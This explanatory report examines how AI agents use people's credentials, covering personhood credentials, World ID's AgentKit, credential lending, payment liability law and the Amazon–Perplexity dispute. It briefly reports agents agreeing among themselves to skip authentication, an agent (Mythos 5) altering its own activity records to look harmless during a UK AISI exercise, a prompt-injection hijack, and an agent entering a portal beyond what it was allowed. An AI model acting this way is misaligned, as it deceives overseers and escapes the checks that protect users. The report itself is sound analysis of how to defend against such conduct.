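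*Toward Web 4.0* also cites an experiment in which agents that were supposed to authenticate each other sometimes agreed not to. Ordinary software should therefore handle authentication, so that one agent can't persuade another to skip it.

### Root secret or limited statement

Ana could let the agent use her credential by giving it s, the root secret. The agent could then produce any proof she could. Alternatively, she could keep s on her phone and give the agent a statement that contains:

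- her pseudonym at the ticket seller
- the agent's public key
- the task, which is to buy up to two tickets for one concert, for no more than $150
- an expiry time of 18:00 today

Her phone produces a proof that covers the whole statement, and the agent signs its request with the key that the statement names.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* describes a similar statement, in which a user called Alice allows one agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The statement carries Alice's own identifier, and services could link her errands if she used it everywhere. Ana's statement therefore uses a pseudonym that only the ticket seller sees.

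The two arrangements differ most after a theft. Suppose 40 services accept Ana's credential and each allows three accounts:

| | Thief has the root secret | Thief has the statement and the agent's key |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | All 40 services | The ticket seller |
| What the thief can do | Open up to 120 accounts, less any Ana already has | Buy two tickets for up to $150 |
| What the thief can learn | Ana's pseudonym at every service | Her pseudonym at the ticket seller |
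| When it stops working | When the issuer cancels it, or it expires | 18:00 today |
| What Ana has to do | Persuade the issuer to replace it | Sign a new statement for a new agent key |

The loss of privacy is permanent, because replacing s doesn't change the records that websites already hold. A thief with s can calculate the pseudonyms Ana has used everywhere, and could pick out her posts if they obtained a forum's old records.

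Ana can replace a stolen password the same day, but a stolen personhood credential is harder to replace because the issuer is meant to refuse anyone a second one. While she tries to convince the issuer that hers was stolen, the thief may use up her allotted accounts or get her pseudonyms banned. She could apply to another issuer, but that helps only at services that accept its credentials. An agent therefore has no good reason to hold the root secret.

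### World ID's tools for agents

World launched AgentKit, which links agents to people who hold a World ID, in March 2026. It lets an agent prove that a unique real person stands behind it without revealing who that person is, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity* explains how its own service uses the tool:

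1. Ana proves that she is a unique person by visiting an Orb, World's iris-scanning device.
2. She registers the address of a cryptocurrency wallet in AgentBook, a registry on World's blockchain.
3. Before each browser session, her agent signs a message with the wallet's key. The message names the web address it wants to use and soon expires.
4. Browserbase checks the signature and the expiry time, and looks up the wallet in the registry.

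If the checks succeed, the agent gets a browser that bot-protection companies recognise. If they fail, it still gets an ordinary browser as long as it has paid.

This is much safer than giving the agent Ana's World ID secret, but the wallet key is still a long-lived secret. Each message expires quickly, but a thief with the key can sign new ones for as long as the wallet stays in the registry. The wallet can also pay for browser sessions, so the thief may get Ana's money too.

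This arrangement also weakens the privacy that nullifiers provide. The wallet has the same address wherever the agent shows it, so two services that compare records can see that the same customer visited both. The address doesn't reveal her name, but one of the services may already know her name from a delivery or a bank payment.

In June 2026, World tested AgentKit by offering 500 hats, one to each verified person. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans behind AI* reports that agents found the shop, applied a discount and completed the orders, and that running extra agents didn't get anyone extra hats. The test shows that a shop can enforce a limit per person even when agents do the buying. It was a weak test of whether the limit holds up against stolen or lent identities, since few people would rent a stranger's identity to get a hat. Setting up AgentKit also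 involves an API key, which is one more secret for the user to protect.

### Why lending weakens the limit

If each credential allows k accounts at a service, someone who controls m stolen or rented credentials can open m × k accounts. A ticket scalper with 500 credentials could open 500 accounts if k is 1, or 1,500 if k is 3. Opening 100,000 accounts would take 100,000 credentials in the first case and 33,334 in the second. Email addresses impose no comparable limit, because one person can create as many as they like.

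Accepting credentials from several issuers raises the number of accounts each person can open. If the seller accepts credentials from three issuers and allows three accounts for each, an honest customer can open nine accounts. A scalper who rents all three credentials from each of 500 people can open 4,500.

Lending happens when the accounts are worth more to the borrower than the credential is to its owner. Suppose a scalper makes $40 from each account by reselling tickets. If each credential allows three accounts (k = 3), the scalper makes $120 per credential and could pay its owner $70 and keep $50, or $25,000 across 500 credentials. With k = 1, the scalper makes only $40 per credential, and an owner who wants $70 will refuse. A low limit reduces both the number of accounts and the price a borrower can afford to pay. AgentLair (2026), an email service for agents, gives each verified person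 three free emails and then charges a cent per email, so a borrowed credential would save three cents.

Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them over to bots, much as paid workers already solve CAPTCHAs. They cite an estimate that the underground trade in registering accounts was worth $4.8 million to $128.1 million a year in 2022. If enough people lend their credentials this way, a valid credential shows only that someone was paid to provide it.

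The privacy protection makes lending a credential safer for its owner. If the ticket seller bans the credential, the forum can't find out, because it knows the owner by a different pseudonym. An owner who never goes to concerts loses nothing from the ban. If services could share bans, lenders would have more to lose, but services could also track everybody else.

Limited statements also make lending easier. An owner who would never give a stranger the root secret might take money for a statement that lets the stranger's agent open one account with the seller. The seller can't distinguish this from Ana's delegation to her own agent, but the account still counts against the owner's limit because the seller counts people, not agents.

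Issuers and services can make lending less attractive in several ways:

- A service can ask for a new proof at each purchase, so the borrower has to go back to the owner every time.
- An issuer can set a short expiry time and require the owner to renew in person or with a face scan.
- An issuer can build all of a person's credentials on the same secret, so that handing over one means handing over all of them. This discourages owners from giving away the secret, but it doesn't stop them from selling limited statements.
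- A service can look for accounts that are active at all hours, though this may also catch honest customers who use agents.

Making credentials easy to replace reduces what a thief can gain, because the owner can quickly cancel a stolen one. But it also lets an owner sell a credential, report it lost and get another. The issuer can at least stop the buyer from using the old credential by cancelling it each time.

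### A person or a named person

A personhood credential would do little to help with Ana's flight, because the airline has to know who is travelling. It also wouldn't let somebody sue the owner of a harmful agent, because it doesn't reveal who the owner is, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge. Both cases require a credential that identifies a named person.

| Situation | What the service needs to know |
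|---|---|
| Two concert tickets per customer | A real person is buying and hasn't reached the limit |
| One vote each in an online poll | A real person is voting for the first time |
| Changing a flight | The named passenger, or somebody acting for her, wants the change |
| Paying from a bank account | The named account holder agrees to this payment |

Some new products cover both kinds of case. UC Today's *What If You Weren't Actually There?* describes Human Principal, which the login company Okta is building to let services check which specific person is behind an agent's action. Okta plans for it to work with World ID, which could let services set limits per person. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World began offering banks its checks, including checks on agents, in October 2026. Such checks can make fake customers harder to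 create, but a bank still needs to know who owns each account.

The European Union is starting from named identity. Under EU law, member states must provide a digital identity wallet, an app in which people can hold official credentials and show only the details a service needs. The WE BUILD consortium, which is testing uses of the wallet, proposed extending the system to agents in a short discussion paper, *Trusted Identities for AI Agents* (27 February 2026). In the paper's example, a customer tells an agent to buy shoes of a particular model in size 37 for up to €100. The wallet system would confirm who holds the payment credential, that the agent belongs to that person, and that the merchant is genuine, so each side could check the other.

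WE BUILD would allow pseudonyms in some settings, for example when people sign content to show that a human is behind it. It doesn't explain how to derive them or how to stop one person from using several.

The paper's signatories include staff of Google, Visa Europe, Bosch and Ericsson, which suggests commercial interest, but the paper describes no working system. The signatories ask the EU to develop a strategy, run pilots and regulate only where strictly necessary. Otsuka and colleagues note that the current wallet law is designed for citizens, not agents. According to Izertis' *Agentic commerce and digital identity*, a WE BUILD working group is studying how shopping agents would affect the wallet and will report to the European Commission.

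The FIDO Alliance plans to certify wallets. In August, Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* reported that the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, expects agents to become noticeable in consumer shopping within 12 to 18 months. Shops may therefore have to decide how to treat agents before wallets are ready for agents to use.

### Exclusion, surveillance and the power of issuers

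About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues, so a scheme that relies on passports would exclude them. Refugees may lose access when they move. Iris or fingerprint scans could reach nearly everyone, but their accuracy may differ between groups, and people need access to a scanner.

Adler and colleagues reply that several issuers could serve different groups, and that services could ask for the credential only for extra features. The second idea helps less if, as they expect, people with trustworthy agents volunteer proof, because agents without it will then look suspicious. People who can't get a credential would face that suspicion too, so a voluntary credential could become necessary in practice. Services that people depend on would have to keep a way to get access without one.

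The surveillance objection has a stronger technical answer, because pseudonyms and zero-knowledge proofs prevent services from using the credential to track someone. Services can still track people by other means, such as an email address or browser details. A dishonest site could also ask Ana to upload her passport "to renew her credential". Enrolling with biometrics adds another risk, since Ana can't change her iris if the scan leaks. Several governments have restricted Worldcoin's data collection, although some of those restrictions were later lifted.

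Even an issuer that learns nothing about how people use their credentials has power over who gets them. A hostile government could refuse credentials to its critics. A dishonest issuer could create as many as it liked for people who don't exist, though audits and published software would help outsiders detect these fakes. Competing issuers would give people a choice, but would also let each person hold more accounts.

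An issuer's financial interests also matter. Dina (2026) reports in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* that the foundation behind World ID raised the money by selling its own cryptocurrency. Adler and colleagues had already warned that such tokens can complicate the relationship between an issuer and its users. Sam Altman co-founded both World and OpenAI, whose agents add to the demand for proof of personhood. *Personhood credentials* had three corresponding authors, two of them employed by OpenAI, though it states that it endorses no particular system.

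### Whether the person wanted this action

A valid credential shows that a real person enrolled, and perhaps that they authorised an agent, but not that they wanted what the agent is doing now. If an injected instruction leads Ana's agent to buy two tickets for the wrong concert, her credential is still genuine. Otsuka and colleagues make the same point about agents' own credentials, which can establish what an agent is but can't guarantee what it will do.

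Ana could narrow the gap by signing a limited statement that names the concert or by approving the exact order. In both cases, the evidence of her consent is what she signed, not the personhood credential.

Adler and colleagues rely on suspension to make people careful with their agents. That is reasonable when someone keeps sending agents to cheat, but a hijacked agent could get Ana banned for something she never asked for. If the service identified her only by an email account, she could sign up again with another, but personhood credentials are designed to make the ban apply to every new account she opens there. A service that adopts them therefore needs a way to block one agent's key without suspending the agent's owner, and a person to hear appeals.

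## Who answers for what an agent does with a person's credentials

Suppose Ana's agent books the $340 flight, and she tells the airline that she never agreed to spend more than $300. If the agent logged in with her password, the airline's records show that Ana chose the flight and paid for it. They would look the same if she had booked it herself and then regretted it.

### Why a shared login leaves no proof

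Neither Ana nor the airline can prove whether she or her agent made the booking. Security engineers use the term non-repudiation for evidence strong enough to stop people from denying what they did. NIST's specialists warn that companies also undermine non-repudiation when they let an agent run commands under an employee's own account.

This helps anyone who wants to avoid blame. A customer who regrets a purchase can say the agent made it, and an airline that made a mistake can say the customer must have. A useful record would contain five things:

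| Part of the record | Entry for Ana's errand |
|---|---|
| User | Ana's account |
| Agent | travel-agent-41, and the company that runs it |
| Permission | Change booking K7Q2MD for up to $300 before 15:00, approved by Ana at 13:40 |
| Action | At 14:12, the agent asked for a later flight costing $340 |
| Result | The airline refused because the price was over the limit |

The permission is the hardest part to record well. A person who presses a button clearly signals what they want, but South points out that an agent may have to work it out from a voice command and a scanned invoice. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, advises companies that they need to be able to show what the customer reviewed and approved, when, and on what conditions, and that a checkbox or voice prompt is not enough. For Ana, that means keeping her original words next to the rule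 the software made from them.

No single party should hold the only copy of the record. The airline knows what the agent requested and what happened next. The company that runs the agent knows what the agent read beforehand. Ana should keep her permission and a receipt, and if she signed the permission, her signature can settle an argument about the limit. The agent must not be able to edit any of these copies, since Mythos 5 altered its earlier activity to look harmless during UK AISI's exercise. Passwords and card numbers don't belong in the record, because thieves could steal them from there too.

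The record also has to last for as long as someone could raise a dispute. UK customers can have up to 13 months to report a wrong payment, so a log that the agent's company deletes after 30 days could be gone before Ana needs it.

### Wrong payments under US law

Regulation E is the US rule for debit cards, prepaid cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts. If a thief uses Ana's debit card and she tells her bank within two business days of finding out, she loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 if she takes longer, and she risks unlimited further losses if she leaves a bank statement unchallenged for more than 60 days. The bank has to prove that she authorised a payment, as the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) explains.

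These limits apply only to "unauthorized" transfers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces the rule, and its *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a transfer as unauthorized if someone other than Ana started it without actual authority and she got no benefit from it. But the definition excludes transfers by a person to whom Ana gave her card, code or other means of access, unless she had already told the bank that this person could no longer make transfers.

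The law is settled on who bears the loss when a debit card is lent, stolen or obtained by fraud. If Ana lends her brother her card for $50 of groceries and he spends $500 on himself, she bears the whole loss. The official comments make a customer "fully liable" when a relative or co-worker goes beyond the authority given. If a pickpocket spends the $500 and she reports it in time, she loses $50. A customer who hands over the card because of fraud or robbery has the same protection.

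How the rule applies to software is a matter of argument. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. If an agent with Ana's bank password makes a wrong payment, a court could read the rule in at least three ways:

- The agent is a tool, so Ana made the payment herself and bears the loss.
- The company that runs the agent is the "person" to whom she gave her password, so she bears the loss, as she would with her brother.
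- If an attacker hijacked the agent, the attacker made the payment. Ana never gave the attacker access, so the bank bears the loss.

Ana therefore has her best argument after a hijack, though the bank could reply that the payment came from an agent she had let in. Her argument over the $340 flight is weak because the bank can say that she benefited by getting the flight.

Lawyers disagree about how clear the answer is. Goodwin calls the question of whether the customer or the bank is liable "largely settled". It says a customer who gives credentials to a person or an AI is liable for what follows, unless the customer had already told the bank that permission was withdrawn or the bank broke its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association still treats the question as open, even though Goodwin's answer would suit its members. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns banks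 that agents could dramatically increase what banks owe. Goodwin is probably right about an agent that overspends, but the exception for fraud makes the answer less certain for a hijacked agent.

Regulators have not settled who answers for what an agent does with a person's credentials. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, found no Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026. Clemens argues in *Agentic Commerce is Coming* that the CFPB should clarify that customers who use an agent keep their rights to dispute payments.

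Regulation Z, a separate rule for credit cards, limits Ana's loss to $50 unless whoever used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority exists when Ana's conduct would lead a reasonable outsider to believe that someone is acting for her, and Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its limits. But Ana can dispute a purchase that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, and the seller then usually bears the loss. A credit card is therefore safer to lend an agent than a debit card or a bank login.

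Ana could also try to recover her money from the company that runs the agent. Goodwin considers this the real unsettled question and gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight. The ticket meets every instruction but leaves the customer only an hour to clear customs and recheck their bags. The customer could say they never authorised a ticket nobody could use. Participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that many people would win small claims like this, because of legal costs and contract clauses that prevent customers from suing as a group.

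Another part of Regulation E might help her. According to the bankers' association OBA (2022), the CFPB has interpreted the rule to cover some payment apps that don't hold the customer's account. Such an app has duties under the rule if it issues its own login and moves money without an agreement with the customer's bank. An AI company that works the same way might have those duties too, but that is an argument by analogy.

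### Wrong payments under UK and EU law

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to £35 of the loss after a theft, or all of it if they acted fraudulently or were grossly negligent with their security details. The bank's record that someone used the right password isn't necessarily enough to prove consent or gross negligence. The EU directive behind these regulations has much the same rules, but with a limit of €50 instead of £35.

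The regulations don't mention AI agents. A bank could argue that giving an agent a password is gross negligence, and Ana could answer that millions of people use these agents as their makers intended. UK law is clearer about companies licensed to start payments from customers' accounts. If one causes an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the customer first and then recovers the money from the company. Ana would be much better protected if her agent's maker had that licence.

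Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to reimburse most customers, up to £85,000, when a fraudster tricks them into sending a domestic transfer. The rule is written for customers who were deceived, so it fits poorly when the fraudster deceived only the agent.

| What happened | US debit card or bank transfer | US credit card | UK bank payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief stole Ana's details | The bank pays all but $50 if she reports it promptly | The card issuer pays all but $50 | The bank pays all but £35, unless she was grossly negligent |
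| Her brother overspent with her permission to pay | Ana pays | Ana probably pays | Depends on what she consented to |
| Her agent overspent | Ana probably pays | Ana probably pays, unless she can dispute the purchase | Unsettled |
| An attacker hijacked her agent | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled, but the bank has to justify refusing a refund |

### Whether a service may refuse an agent

Many services forbid customers to share a login, so Ana may break her contract with the airline as soon as she gives an agent her password. The airline could then close her account. Amazon has gone further and sued the maker of a shopping agent.

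Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop in the user's Amazon account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not welcome in the store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser". Amazon sued the next month under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon while the case continued.

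On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled that order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) lists what Amazon had to show, starting with intentional access to a computer without authorization. The judges took "access" to mean entering the computer system itself, and Amazon's case failed because they found that the user had done that, with the assistant's help. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes their description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary users into criminals.

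MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that in the latest ruling, on 10 September, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop the assistant. This doesn't establish a general right to bring an agent to any website. The August decision concerned a temporary order and addressed only the meaning of "access" on the facts then before the court. The judges added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

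Amazon bases its case against Perplexity's shopping assistant, Comet, on openness and property. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes its claim that trespass with code is as unlawful as trespass with a lockpick. Amazon also says Comet makes shopping worse for customers by interfering with Amazon's recommendations. Before the lawsuit, Perplexity called Amazon's legal threat bullying. ConsumerAffairs' *Battle of the robots* reports Perplexity's position that people may choose their own assistant and that Comet keeps their credentials on their own devices. The digital rights group EFF supported Perplexity in court, arguing that users, not the company, operate the tool.

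Both companies have commercial motives too. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes a wider fight over who will control the relationship with shoppers. Amazon has good reason to ask agents to identify themselves, since honest records depend on it. But a service can use that identification to shut out every agent except its own, which gives competitors a reason not to identify theirs.

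Amazon now relies more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Amazon amended its complaint to accuse Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers do. If Amazon proves that Perplexity's servers do more than the judges believed, that could reopen the question of who accesses the store. Amazon also blocked Meta's new assistant, Muse, that month, saying that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says that Muse uses secure storage and "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". Such storage reduces the danger of a leak, but it doesn't address Amazon's complaint that Muse doesn't identify itself.

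The August decision may be worse for customers than for Perplexity, because if it is the user who accesses the store, the user also breaks its terms. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. Ana is more likely to face a blocked session or a closed account than a lawsuit, but she could lose her booking history or air miles if her account is closed.

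### How banks and budgeting apps replaced shared passwords

Banks had a similar dispute with budgeting apps. In 1999, the company Yodlee began collecting customers' bank passwords to log in as them and copy their balances. Mint, which launched in 2007, made the practice popular. These apps only needed to read transactions, but they held passwords that could often be used to move money too. In 2015, several large US banks temporarily restricted the apps' access, citing security and the load on their servers.

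In January 2017, 18 years after Yodlee started, JPMorgan Chase and Intuit, which owned Mint, agreed to use connections that customers approve at the bank and can cancel without changing their password. Many apps kept collecting passwords for banks that didn't offer such connections.

Private deals drove most of the change in the United States, while law drove it in Europe. A 2015 EU directive gave licensed companies the right to access customers' accounts, with the customers' consent, without a contract with the bank. The UK competition authority ordered the nine largest banks to build standard connections, which started operating in January 2018.

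A small British app therefore doesn't have to persuade each bank, but it needs a licence or a partner that has one. A small US app usually buys its connections from an intermediary such as Plaid, which agreed in 2025 to pay JPMorgan for access and could pass that cost on to the apps. In 2010 Congress provided for a customer's right to share bank data, but the Consumer Bankers Association reported in January 2026 that the CFPB was still revising the rules. As Clemens notes, it is still unsettled who may act as a customer's "representative", and the answer could decide which AI companies get access.

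Agents could follow the same path. An airline or shop that builds a safer connection will also control who may use it and at what price. Without a right of access, a ban on shared passwords would favour AI companies large enough to negotiate with Amazon.

### Why an agent isn't like an attorney

The law has long allowed one person to act in another's name. Ana, for example, can sign a power of attorney that lets her sister do certain things for her. Like a narrow token, the document can list the permitted acts, and Ana can cancel it while she is mentally capable. But a bank that hasn't heard about the cancellation can generally still rely on the document.

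Ana's sister would also owe her a duty. The Consumer Bankers Association quotes the law of Washington State, which requires someone with a power of attorney to follow the person's reasonable expectations where known, and otherwise to act in the person's best interest. They must also act in good faith, take care and avoid conflicts of interest. Ana's sister would probably realise that Ana doesn't want a 5 a.m. flight. If she broke her duty, a court could order her to repay the money.

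Software can't owe a duty or pay damages. The standard US summary of agency law defines agency as a relationship between persons, and participants at the symposium disagreed about whether that definition covers AI agents. The company behind the agent could take on the duties, though its terms may exclude them. This matters most when the company has a conflict of interest. In most states, an estate agent who takes money from someone other than the buyer must tell the buyer. An AI company that earns commission from one airline may have no equivalent duty to tell Ana.

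Ana may still have to honour contracts the software makes. Under a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, programs can form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms. She could therefore have the obligations of someone who has appointed an attorney, without the protections.

### Limits that don't depend on spotting the agent

To keep records on agents, refuse them or set special terms for them, a service has to know when it is dealing with one. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, advises public services and businesses not to count on being able to tell. Some agents sign their requests, but others work in the user's browser and may look just like the user. A valid session shows control of the account, but the service shouldn't treat it as proof that a human acted.

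In the August briefing, when an agent declares itself, the service checks who runs it, whether the person's permission covers this exact action, and whether that permission is still valid. Before any action with serious consequences, the service also applies its own safeguards, whether or not it has detected an agent. These include a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person, a receipt and a way to undo the action.

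Ana's airline could let anyone logged in to her account search for flights and view bookings. It could ask for a new passkey approval before changing the account's email address, and hold any transfer of air miles for 24 hours so that she can cancel it. These limits would work against a hijacked agent, a careless one, and a thief with a stolen session cookie. The request for approval has to reach Ana by a route the agent can't use.

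Customers without agents would face the same extra steps, and too many steps would teach people to approve without reading. Some actions, such as revealing a medical record, can't be undone. The briefing's rule for declared agents, "No signature, no entry", could also backfire, because a developer whose agent lacks an accepted signature can have it use the customer's ordinary login instead. Services could encourage developers to declare their agents by giving declared agents higher limits or fewer interruptions.

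Loosemore acknowledges that early payment schemes show only that the approach can work, and that the approach may not suit benefits, health or housing. Limits on single actions do little about volume. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property tax valuations rose by 400% after a commercial AI platform began filing them. People had chosen to file those objections, so asking each person to confirm would not have reduced the number much. Such limits also would not stop an agent that gets in without using anyone's account, as OpenAI's did at the Medicare portal.
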